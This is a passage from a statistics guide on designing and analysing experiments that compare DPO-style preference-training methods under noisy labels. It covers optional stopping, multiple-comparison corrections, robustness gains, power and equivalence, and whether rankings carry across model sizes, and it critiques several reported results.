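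How much extra runs raise the false-positive rate depends on the experimenter's rule for adding them. If two methods are equal and the experimenter doubles the number of runs once after any non-significant result, the rate is about 8%. If they do this only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10, it is about 6%. *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* (Reinagel, 2023) makes a similar point about laboratory research, where the usual warnings assume unlimited extra samples or a first result far from significance. But an experimenter who decides along the way rarely knows what they would have done after a different result. Without a known rule, nobody can calculate the false-positive rate, so the final p-value has no clear meaning.

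Someone who wants the option to stop early can plan the extra tests in advance. *Sequential Analysis*, another chapter of Lakens's textbook, explains that a stricter threshold at each test controls the overall error rate. The simplest version divides the 5% equally, so a plan with tests after five and ten runs requires p < 0.025 each time. This is somewhat stricter than necessary, because the second test reuses the data from the first.

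*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia et al., 2023) presents a sequential test for comparing robot-control algorithms. In its main example, each method gets five training runs, then further batches of five until the test finds a difference or reaches a fixed maximum. In one set of comparisons with a maximum of 30 runs, five runs per method were enough to separate two algorithms on an easy task. On another task, the same two algorithms showed no significant difference after 30 runs. This does not establish that they perform equally there, although the paper describes them that way. For small samples, the test's guarantee covers only comparisons of whole score distributions, not of their means, so the test can report a difference when two methods have equal means but different spreads.

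An experimenter who wants to check the results after every run can use an anytime-valid method, which controls the error rate no matter when the experiment stops. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) provides such tests and intervals for normally distributed scores. The experimenter can apply them to paired differences and stop as soon as the interval excludes zero. However, the interval is wider than a planned t test would give for the same number of runs.

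### Dividing a fixed budget

More seeds do not help much when the test set is too small. Suppose the paired differences vary by 1.4 points between runs and, as in the earlier example, the seed-averaged results on individual test pairs have a standard deviation of 0.25. The combined standard error of the lead is then:

| Shared seeds | Test pairs | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 1.3 points |
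| 10 | 500 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.6 points |

With 500 test pairs, doubling the training budget barely reduces the error, while scoring ten times as many pairs takes little compute and nearly halves it. Designers of a synthetic benchmark should therefore add test pairs first, until the error from the choice of pairs is clearly smaller than the error from training. Small test sets can be badly misleading, as when one of Verma's models scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500.

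The remaining budget has to cover both seeds and noise settings. At about $3 a run, $975 pays for 325 runs, or 65 for each of five methods, not counting tuning. The designer could use five seeds in each of 13 noise settings, or 13 seeds in each of five settings. With a spread of two points and unpaired runs, the designer can detect a difference of about 4.0 points in any one setting under the first plan, and about 2.3 points under the second.

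The second plan is better for deciding which method to use at a particular noise type and rate. The first plan can be better for comparing average performance across the grid, because all 65 runs of each method contribute to that average. It is also more likely to reveal an unexpected failure at some setting, although the designer would need more runs to confirm the failure.

Some noise settings may also need more seeds than others. Severe noise leaves less signal in the labels, so a method's score may depend more on which labels happen to be wrong. If the spread of unpaired runs is one point without noise and three points at 40% noise, detecting a two-point difference takes about five runs per method in the first setting and 36 in the second. But leads can also be much larger when noise is severe, as FA-DPO's was on UltraFeedback, and a large lead takes few runs to confirm. The pilot shows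 whether the spread grows with noise, and extra seeds should go to the settings that matter for the decision.

### When only three runs are affordable

Three runs per method can support a claim about a very large difference. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026), which studies training across separate devices, reports that its tests with three seeds have very low power. Its main claim rests on a difference about 20 times the largest spread of any method, with p < 0.001. In another comparison, a 3-billion-parameter model gives an interval from −0.0114 to 0.0114 in loss. The difference of 0.0043 found with a smaller model lies inside that interval, so the paper treats the question as undecided.

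Three runs can also rule out large benefits. In the study of weight constraints, another version had mixed results across seeds at two training budgets. The interval excluded improvements in loss of more than 0.0049 at the smallest budget and more than 0.0003 at the largest. Someone who needed a larger improvement could reject that version without knowing whether it slightly improved or worsened the loss.

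Most three-run results allow only a more modest claim. If B's leads over A are +2.0, −0.5 and +1.5 points, the mean is 1.0 and the 95% paired interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3. B averaged one point more in these runs, but the data are compatible with anything from B being about two points worse to about four points better. They don't justify calling the methods equal or B better. Lakens also recommends reporting which differences the design could have detected. Calculating this from a separate estimate of the spread shows how large a difference the experiment could have missed.

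A team may still have to choose between methods A and B. If B is truly one point better and unpaired scores have a standard deviation of two points between runs, B has the higher mean score 64% of the time with one run per method, 73% with three and 79% with five. Picking the higher mean after three runs is therefore reasonable when the methods cost about the same and the team can easily switch back, but three runs are too few to publish a claim that B is better.

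## Comparing many methods across many noise settings

Suppose a designer tests five robust methods against plain DPO, under three noise types at four severities each. That makes 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 comparisons, each with its own test at the 5% level. If all six methods were equally good in every setting, about three of the 60 tests would still come out significant, a calculation that *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) also makes for 60 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

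$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

In practice the tests are correlated, because all five methods are compared with the same DPO runs in each setting. This lowers the chance of at least one false positive only to about 91%, and the expected number stays at three. But the false positives tend to come in groups. If DPO happens to have poor runs at 20% uniform flips, several methods will seem to beat it there, and readers may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

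About half of the false positives favour the new method. A paper that lists only its significant wins will therefore include one or two on average, even if none of its methods improves on DPO.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 60 tests, a p-value has to fall below 0.05/60 = 0.00083, which keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

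This standard is very hard to meet with few runs. In a single planned test with five paired runs, the mean lead must exceed 1.2 standard deviations of the paired differences. In a grid of 60 tests, it must exceed 4.0. With ten runs, these thresholds fall to 0.7 and 1.6. In the earlier example with five shared seeds, B's lead of 1.2 points has a p-value of 0.003. That result is good evidence if it was the only planned comparison, but it would not meet the standard for a grid of 60.

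The Holm correction gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. The experimenter sorts the $m$ p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and accepts results until a p-value exceeds its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. The experimenter compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05\,k/m$, finds the largest p-value within its limit, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. This procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among accepted results. The table shows the three sets of limits for five tests.

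| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

One of these results is significant under Bonferroni, three under Holm and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm is the better choice for claims that readers are meant to act on. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening, where a false positive leads to only a few extra runs.

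Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, criticises the routine use of Bonferroni for comparisons that share test items, because their errors are strongly correlated and the correction becomes too strict. But a shared baseline alone makes little difference. For five comparisons with many runs, Dunnett's test, which compares several treatments with one control, lowers the critical value only from Bonferroni's 2.58 standard errors to 2.51.

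The correction also depends on how the experimenter groups the tests. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, divides 290 tests into seven families of 10 to 150 and applies the Holm correction separately within each. Each family has at most a 5% chance of containing a false positive, but the chance that at least one of the seven does can reach about 30%. Grouping tests by question is reasonable if the experimenter fixes the groups before seeing any results.

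That study compares methods with a permutation test, which reverses the signs of the paired differences in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With $n$ seeds, the smallest possible p-value is $2/2^n$, so getting below a threshold of 0.00083 takes at least 12 seeds. A t test can get below it with fewer seeds because it assumes normally distributed scores, but a p-value that small depends heavily on that assumption.

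Corrections for multiple comparisons also don't help if the p-values are wrong. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) compares its variant of DPO with ordinary DPO on seven models and three sets of mathematics problems, with three seeds each. It reports that all 21 paired t tests gave p < 0.0001, well below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0024. But with three seeds, a p-value of 0.0001 would require a t value of about 100. The reported t values lie between 14.6 and 18.6, which correspond to p-values of about 0.003 to 0.005, so none of the 21 tests meets the Bonferroni limit.

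The method probably helps on these problems. Its leads range from 4.5 to 5.6 points, while scores vary between seeds by at most half a point, and all 21 tests would remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. A single planned test would have suited the data better. The experimenters could have averaged the 21 leads within each seed and tested whether the three averages differ from zero.

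### Why the winner's lead is too large

Picking the best of several methods inflates its score, just as picking the best of several tuning trials does. Suppose five methods are exactly as good as DPO, each has five runs, and scores vary between runs by two points. Each mean then has a standard error of 0.9 points. On average, the best of the five will score about 1.0 point above its true mean, and the best of 20 such methods about 1.7 points above. The largest lead in a grid of 60 comparisons will average almost three points, even though no method is better.

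The remedy is again a new set of runs for the winner. DPO needs new runs too, because the winner may have stood out in a setting where DPO scored poorly by chance.

How strict the selection rule should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies AI agents that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and test them on the same benchmark. In three of its 30 runs, a rule that picks the best-scoring candidate adopted 35 changes, six of which were false promotions, while a Bonferroni-style rule adopted only two changes, neither of them false. But over all 30 runs, the best-candidate rule improved the system by an average of 7.0 points and the Bonferroni-style rule by only 2.4, so the stricter rule missed most of the real gains. A team that can easily undo a bad choice may reasonably prefer the lenient rule, but a published claim that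 one method is better should pass a strict one.

### Robustness as a difference of differences

People often call a method robust because it scores higher than DPO on noisy data. But it may have been just as far ahead on clean data, in which case its advantage has nothing to do with noise. A testable definition is that a robust method loses less than the baseline when the labels go from clean to noisy. For a method B and a baseline A, the robustness gain is

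$$R = (B_{\text{noisy}} - A_{\text{noisy}}) - (B_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{clean}})$$

Statisticians call this an interaction because it measures how much the method's effect depends on the noise. It also equals the baseline's loss minus B's loss. The table gives invented accuracies for plain DPO and three other methods.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% noise | Loss | Lead, clean | Lead, noisy | $R$ |
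|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 78 | 70 | 8 | | | |
| B | 81 | 73 | 8 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| C | 77 | 72 | 5 | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| D | 68 | 67 | 1 | −10 | −3 | +7 |

Method B has the highest score under noise, so a team with noisy data should choose it. But it leads only because it was already three points ahead on clean labels. It is better than DPO in general but no more robust. Method C is more robust than DPO, but is the better choice only if the data are noisy. Method D has the largest robustness gain but the lowest scores, because it learns so little from the labels that noise can't lower its score much. A paper should therefore report both the score and the robustness gain.

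The UltraFeedback test by Luo and colleagues showed a true robustness gain, because the added flips hurt DPO but not their own method.

Robustness gains are harder to measure than leads because they combine four means instead of two. With unrelated runs, the standard error is $\sqrt2$ times as large, so the same precision takes twice as many runs per method in each setting. Five runs per method in each setting, with a spread of two points, give a 95% interval of about 3.8 points either side. Using the same seeds for the clean and noisy runs may narrow this interval. The experimenter can then calculate $R$ for each seed and apply a paired t interval to the results.

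The clean runs also affect every robustness gain in the grid. If DPO scores low by chance on clean labels, its loss from noise looks too small at all 12 noise settings, and every other method looks less robust than it is. The noise-free setting should therefore get more runs than any other. With 12 noise settings compared against it, the most efficient split gives it about three and a half times as many runs as each of them.

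The result can also depend on the scale used to measure the drop in accuracy. Suppose one method falls from 95% to 90% accuracy and another from 75% to 65%. The first loses half as many points, but its error rate doubles while the second's rises by only 40%. On a log-odds scale, which many statistical models use for accuracies, the first loses 0.75 and the second 0.48. Percentage points are easier to understand, but the designer should choose the scale in advance and avoid comparing methods whose clean scores are far apart.

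Lee and colleagues aim to measure robustness in *B-Pref*, but they report a separate score for each simulated teacher. They divide each return by that of reinforcement learning with the true reward. This puts different tasks on a common scale, but it doesn't remove an algorithm's general advantage. PEBBLE, the newer of their two algorithms, beat PrefPPO on most tasks. To judge which is more robust, a reader has to compare each algorithm's score under a faulty teacher with its own score under the perfect one.

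### Averages, worst cases and single settings

A team that knows what its label errors look like should consult the closest setting in the grid. Other teams need a summary across all the settings, and the choice of summary can change which method comes out ahead. Here are made-up examples of two methods' leads over DPO, averaged over noise severities.

| Method | Uniform | Close-call | Feature-tied | Average | Worst |
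|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| C | +5 | +4 | −3 | +2 | −3 |

The methods tie on average, but the tie depends on which noise types the designer included. Adding Gaussian reward error, which is almost the same as close-call noise, would probably give C another lead of about four points and raise its average to 2.5. The average should therefore weight each noise type by how common the designer expects it to be, and count near-duplicates once.

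Averaging a method's lead across settings gives a much more precise estimate than any single setting. If the lead in each of 12 settings has a standard error of 1.3 points and the runs are independent, the average has a standard error of about 0.4. Averaging also reduces the 60 tests to five, one per method, with a Bonferroni limit of 0.01.

The worst case matters to a team that cannot tell what kind of errors it has. But the lowest of several measured leads is biased downwards, for the same reason that the highest is biased upwards. With the same standard error, a method that truly leads by two points in all 12 settings will have a measured worst case of about zero. To avoid this bias, the experimenter can find the worst setting with one group of seeds and measure the lead there with another.

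A summary over settings also depends on how the experimenter combines the runs within each one. Lee and colleagues used the interquartile mean over ten runs, which is the average of roughly the middle half. Common software drops the two lowest and two highest of ten scores and averages the other six. Suppose nine runs score between 70 and 74 and one collapses to 50:

$$50,\ 70,\ 71,\ 71,\ 72,\ 72,\ 72,\ 73,\ 73,\ 74$$

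The ordinary mean is 69.8 and the interquartile mean is 71.8. The interquartile mean better describes a typical run, but it would hardly change if a second run collapsed, so the number of failed runs should appear next to it.

### A model with method, noise and seed effects

A statistical model can use all the runs at once. If $y_{mcs}$ is the score of method $m$ in noise setting $c$ with seed $s$, a suitable model is

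$$y_{mcs} = \mu + \alpha_m + \gamma_c + (\alpha\gamma)_{mc} + u_s + v_{ms} + e_{mcs}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how good the method is in general, and $\gamma_c$ is how easy the setting is. The term $(\alpha\gamma)_{mc}$ measures how far the method departs in that setting from its general level, and robustness gains are differences between such terms. The seed shifts all methods by $u_s$ and method $m$ by an additional $v_{ms}$, and $e_{mcs}$ is the remaining variation.

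Leaving out $v_{ms}$ is a serious mistake if the same seeds are reused in every setting. Suppose seed 3 gives a method a favourable data order in all 12 settings. Without $v_{ms}$, the model treats five seeds in 12 settings as 60 independent results, and its intervals for the method's overall lead are too narrow.

Estimating $v_{ms}$ takes more than a few seeds. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), the effect of one form of self-training based on majority votes reversed between seeds. Accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three seeds, and the reversal remained when all three were scored on the same problems. The paper reports the three results separately because three seeds are too few to justify combining them into one p-value.

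With three to ten seeds, a simpler analysis is safer. The experimenter averages each method's lead over all the noise settings within a seed, then computes a paired t interval from those averages. *Probe with Participation Trophies* does much the same when it averages over training checkpoints before comparing seeds. Robustness gains can also be reduced to one number per seed, the slope of the method's lead against the noise rate. For example, if the lead is −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 points at noise rates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40%, the slope is one point per ten percentage points of noise. A single test on these slopes then replaces four separate tests for that noise type.

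### The sweep of 20 DPO variants

Li compared plain DPO with 19 variants in 100 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each method kept its published default settings, and the preference pairs came from a model's own answers to the GSM8K training problems. Li tested each variant against DPO with a Welch t test, which allows two groups to have different spreads, and used a Bonferroni correction to set the threshold at 0.05/19 = 0.0026. The table gives some of the results.

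| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Hinge | 49.87% | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.945 |
| Plain DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | < 0.0001 |

With either the Holm or the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, only SimPO differs significantly from DPO, and it is worse. Li concludes that the apparent improvements are noise and that people can safely use plain DPO.

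The tests have too little power to support that conclusion. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect an effect of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. With five runs per method, the power to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is actually about 20% at the ordinary 5% threshold and about 2% at the corrected threshold. Reaching 80% power at the corrected threshold requires a difference of about 3.4 standard deviations, which is almost eight points given DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points. Detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations with the same power and threshold would require about 49 runs per method.

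One point is also less than half a standard deviation here, not 0.8 standard deviations. DPO's spread was smaller, about 0.75 points, in the three runs Li made after repairing the seeds. Even with that spread, the chance of detecting a one-point improvement at the corrected threshold would be under 10%.

The tests had little power to detect differences, since even AlphaPO's eight-point deficit is not significant. For ORPO, the interval matching the corrected threshold runs from about two points worse than DPO to ten points better, so the result doesn't settle whether ORPO is better or worse than DPO.

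There is also some evidence that the variants differ. If they were all equally good and had the spread that Li measured, their five-run means would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the other 18 means have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and an overall test of whether they are equal gives p < 0.0001. By this estimate, about a fifth of the variance between the means is noise. Moving each mean a fifth of the way towards the group's average, a standard correction for the luck that inflates top scores, reduces ORPO's lead from 4.1 to about 3.3 points.

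This calculation relies on the measured spread, which is in doubt because 12 methods have identical training losses. If those models were not retrained for each seed, the differences may reflect the particular trained models rather than the methods, and new training runs could change the order.

The repaired runs avoid this problem for a few methods. In those runs, IPO led DPO by an average of 3.2 points (95% paired interval 1.8 to 4.5). This lead remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three DPO variants in that experiment (uncorrected p = 0.01). In the larger sweep, IPO's lead was 2.6 points and was not significant. With only three seeds and one set of test problems, this is moderate evidence that IPO is better than plain DPO on this task, and it contradicts the advice that no variant is worth trying.

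### What it takes to show that methods are equal

Two methods, like two noise types, can be called equal only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within a margin fixed in advance. For a test at the 5% level, *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* uses the 90% interval.

In the paper's main example, two training methods for an image model had detection scores within 0.006 of each other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalence margin was 0.01, but with two runs per method the test could not establish equivalence (p = 0.33). In a simulation based on the observed variation, two runs per method had about a 3% chance of establishing it. Even if the methods were identical, reaching an 80% chance would have taken about 12 runs per method.

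The same check shows that five runs are too few to establish that the Hinge variant and DPO in Li's sweep are equivalent within two points. The Hinge variant's mean is 0.1 points higher, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2.7 to +2.9 points. The p-value of 0.945 does not prove that the two are equal. If they truly are, about 25 runs of each would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

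## Whether results carry over to larger models and human labels

Twenty-five runs per method can show that two methods perform equally well on one benchmark with one base model (the model that training starts from). They provide no evidence about larger models or human labels, because every run used the same base model and the same artificial labels.

Suppose a robust method's true lead over DPO varies between base models with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the measured lead on any one model varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Using the lead measured on one model to predict the lead on another then gives a typical error of 2.3 points after three runs, 2.2 after ten and 2.1 after a hundred. Almost all of this error comes from the change of model. A new source of labels adds its own error. The model and the label source need separate tests, because if both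 change at once and the ranking changes, the experimenter can't tell which change caused it.

### Method rankings at four model sizes

Li trained Qwen models of four sizes with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and four preference methods, then scored them on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Li did not run IPO at 3 billion parameters.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
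|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT ranked first and SimPO last, while at 7 billion SimPO ranked first and SFT last. Nine of the ten pairings among the five methods reversed order between the two sizes, and only IPO stayed ahead of KTO. Li attributes the change to size itself and recommends SimPO for models of 7 billion parameters or more trained with LoRA.

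At 7 billion parameters, SimPO leads SFT by 9.4 points, or about six standard errors if we count only the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. Its lead over DPO is only 1.4 standard errors. That comparison also rests on effectively one run of each method, because the sampler fault caused the zero spread reported beside both scores. The experiment is only indirect evidence about noise tests, since the task was mathematics with no added label errors. The 20-variant sweep, which includes two robust methods, covers only the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

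### What else changed with size

Li trained the three smaller models by full fine-tuning and the largest with LoRA, so the reversal could have come from LoRA. To test this, Li compared the two forms of training at 3 billion parameters. With LoRA, SFT scored 18.04%, DPO 16.00% and SimPO 6.90%. These were close to the full fine-tuning scores, and Li concluded that LoRA made no difference.

However, the LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO match Li's original full fine-tuning scores to the last digit. Models trained in two different ways would rarely solve exactly the same number of the 1,319 problems, and a match for both methods is even less likely. The LoRA option may have had no effect in those runs, or the same results may appear under both headings. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that LoRA is harmless, and there is no full fine-tuning run at 7 billion parameters to compare against.

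The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ at every size and for both forms of training. Yeh and Li used a rate 50 times as high for LoRA with matrices of the same rank. A very low rate may have left the largest model nearly unchanged under SFT, which would explain why it gained only 0.6 points.

The largest model may also have had less to learn from the training data. SFT trains on reference solutions, and this model already solved three quarters of the test problems before training. The preference pairs came from a model's own answers, so if each model size supplied its own answers, the pairs also changed with size.

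### How much depends on the answer format

Li's main scores count an answer only if it appears in the required format. A second, flexible rule also accepts a number outside that format. The scores below at 1.5 billion parameters come from the runs before the seed repair.

| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 1.5 billion, flexible | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
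| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under the flexible rule, DPO ranks first at 7 billion parameters and SimPO ranks fourth, only 0.7 points ahead of SFT. Whether SimPO is the best method at that size therefore depends on which rule the experimenter uses to read the answers. SFT falls from first to last under both rules, so its change in rank is stronger evidence than SimPO's that something about the larger set-up changed the ranking.

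Li interprets SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting. But in the evaluation program Li used, the flexible rule takes the last number in the response. A response that gives the right answer in the required form and then continues with more numbers passes the strict rule but fails the flexible one. If each method gets the higher of its two scores, SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points, which is less than one standard error.

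The scores at 3 billion parameters are even harder to interpret. The starting model solved 62.9% of the problems under the flexible rule and 10.7% under the strict one. Training with SFT, DPO or SimPO lowered the flexible score to between 40 and 45% in the original runs, but SFT and DPO raised the strict score.

### SimPO's settings

SimPO's poor results on small models may also come from its settings. Its loss compares the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the two responses and asks for a minimum lead $\gamma$:

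$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. For SimPO, Li lists $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the same $\beta$ as for DPO. But DPO multiplies $\beta$ by a sum over tokens, while SimPO multiplies it by an average. In a 100-token response, a $\beta$ of 0.1 therefore gives each token a weight of 0.1 in DPO and 0.001 in SimPO.

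The two averages would have to differ by $0.5/0.1 = 5$ to reach the target lead, which would make a typical token in the better response about 150 times as probable as a typical token in the worse one ($e^5 \approx 148$). Few pairs have a difference close to that. The update's weight is 0.62 when the averages are equal and still 0.60 when they differ by 1, so SimPO updates the model almost as strongly on pairs it already ranks correctly.

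Anyone drawing conclusions about SimPO from these results should first compare $\beta$ with the values its designers recommend and repeat the small runs with a larger $\beta$. $\beta$ alone can't explain the reversal, because it was the same at every model size. But it could explain the reversal in combination with LoRA and the low learning rate, which may have limited the damage at 7 billion parameters.

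### When a change in ranking is real

Noise alone often makes two methods appear to swap ranks between model sizes. In the earlier example, where B is truly one point better than A and scores vary by two points, B wins 64% of the time with one run of each method. If the same holds at two model sizes, both sizes give the same winner only 54% of the time (0.64² + 0.36²), even though size has no effect. With five runs of each method, they give the same winner 66% of the time.

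At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO rises from last place on GSM8K to second on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. Li calls this an inversion, but all five methods tested on MATH scored between 26.5 and 27.0%, and each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the methods are better described as tied on MATH.

As with robustness gains, whether a lead shrinks with model size should be judged by testing the difference between the leads on the small and large models. A lead that is significant only on the small model has not necessarily shrunk. Suppose B leads by 2.0 points on a small model, with a standard error of 0.6, and by 0.5 points on a large one, with a standard error of 0.8. The change is −1.5 points with a standard error of 1.0, so its 95% interval runs from about −3.5 to 0.5. The lead may have shrunk, but the data are also compatible with no change.

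It isn't clear from theory whether a robust method's lead should grow or shrink as models get larger. In the analysis by Im and Li, noise does less harm when good and bad examples are well separated, so larger models may benefit less from a robust method if they separate the examples better. But the analysis covers only the part of training where the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. Over several passes through the data, a larger model may memorise flipped labels more easily and so benefit more.

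### When small experiments predict larger ones

Small experiments can still be informative. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* for the choice of pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets and scored them on ten multiple-choice tests. In about 80% of the 300 pairs of datasets, the one that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from curves fitted to several small sizes, but none beat comparing the datasets at one size with the same amount of computing.

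Predictions were better on tests where the datasets' scores were far apart or varied little between seeds. Comparisons of DPO variants often meet neither condition, so the 80% figure needs a separate test before anyone applies it to alignment methods. The target models were also small, and Magnusson and colleagues observed that the datasets' performance curves often crossed as model size increased.

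Their method is still worth copying in two respects. They adjusted the learning rate and batch size to each model size, so that a dataset would not rank lower merely because the settings suited another size. They also tried measuring the average probability the small models gave to the correct answer, instead of their accuracy. This raised the share of correct predictions on two sets of programming problems from near chance to about 80%.

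A preference benchmark can record a similar score, the average of $\sigma(m)$ over the clean test pairs, where $m$ is the model's margin in favour of the better response. This score works for comparing runs that use the same loss, for example on different data. It doesn't compare different losses fairly, because IPO is designed to keep margins small and would score below DPO at equal accuracy. The average true reward of generated text is a better continuous score for comparing methods.

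### Several base models or several seeds

Even base models of the same size can respond differently to the same training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in their pretraining seed. The researchers put each base model through the same safety training twice and measured how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse harmful requests.

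| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining dataset | 49% | 12 to 70% |
| Base model, same dataset | 32% | 16 to 59% |
| Seed of the safety training | 19% | 11 to 37% |

Suppose these shares held for a benchmark with a budget of six runs per method and base models from a single dataset. Averaging six seeds on one base model would give a variance of 32 + 19/6 = 35, while averaging one seed on each of six base models would give (32 + 19)/6 = 8.5. For the same amount of training, the first design would have about twice the standard error.

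The advantage is probably smaller for a comparison between methods. A base model that refuses few requests after DPO may also refuse few after a robust variant, and this tendency cancels in the paired difference. The difference then varies across base models only as far as one method's lead depends on the base model. Chang and colleagues used a single training procedure, so their data can't show how large that dependence is.

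PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li's comparison of ways to clean preference data, provides more direct evidence. Their most successful method removes a pair when at least four of six public reward models disagree with its label. They trained five base models with DPO on four public datasets, with and without this cleaning, and scored the responses with a separate reward model. The table shows how much cleaning changed the average score.

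| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | +1.09 | +0.11 | +2.65 | −0.16 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +1.42 | −0.05 | +1.43 | 0.00 |
| phi-2 | +0.66 | −0.07 | +1.63 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | +1.42 | +0.05 | +2.71 | −0.12 |

On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the committee helped every model, so the 1-billion-parameter result would have been a good guide to the larger ones. On the other two datasets, the effect was small, and the committee helped some models and hurt others. The largest Llama improved on all four datasets, so testing only that model would have missed these mixed results.

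A t interval over base models summarises such results well. For the committee on HH-RLHF, the average gain over five models is 1.2, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 1.6. Another procedure uses the number of tags a tagging model assigns to a prompt as a sign of complexity, and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags. Its average gain on HH-RLHF is 0.2, with an interval of −0.9 to 1.3. The interval is wide because the score rose by 1.0 for Mistral and fell by 1.2 for phi-2. Extra seeds on Mistral could not have revealed the loss on phi-2. Yeh and Li give only one score for each combination, with no spread, so part of this variation may come from retraining, but the interval over models includes that too.

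After two or three runs on one base model, an experimenter usually learns more by using a different base model for the next runs. Magnusson and colleagues have released all their models, including three pretraining runs for each dataset at 1 billion parameters, so the experimenter doesn't need to train base models from scratch.

### Artificial errors and real disagreement

Human labels differ from artificially flipped labels in more than their noise rate. Reversing a flipped label restores the correct one, but many doubtful labels in real data have no correct version. Yeh and Li tried both removing the pairs that their committee rejected and reversing those pairs' labels. With the largest Llama, removal gave the higher average score on all four datasets.

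If the rejected labels had simply been flipped, reversing them should have worked at least as well as discarding them, because reversal keeps more data. Yeh and Li inspected 50 rejected pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many with poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, which tend to produce generic or invented responses. Some other rejected labels were correct, so reversing them added errors. A benchmark with random flips would favour reversal whenever the detector is accurate, so a team that relied on it could choose the worse treatment.

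Some of the scores in PrefCleanBench are hard to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, DPO scored 6.3 on the original data. Removing the pairs that all six reward models rejected lowered the score to 3.3, while removing the larger group that a majority rejected raised it to 8.5. Cleaning alone would be unlikely to cause both a drop and a rise, and unusual training runs may account for part of the pattern.

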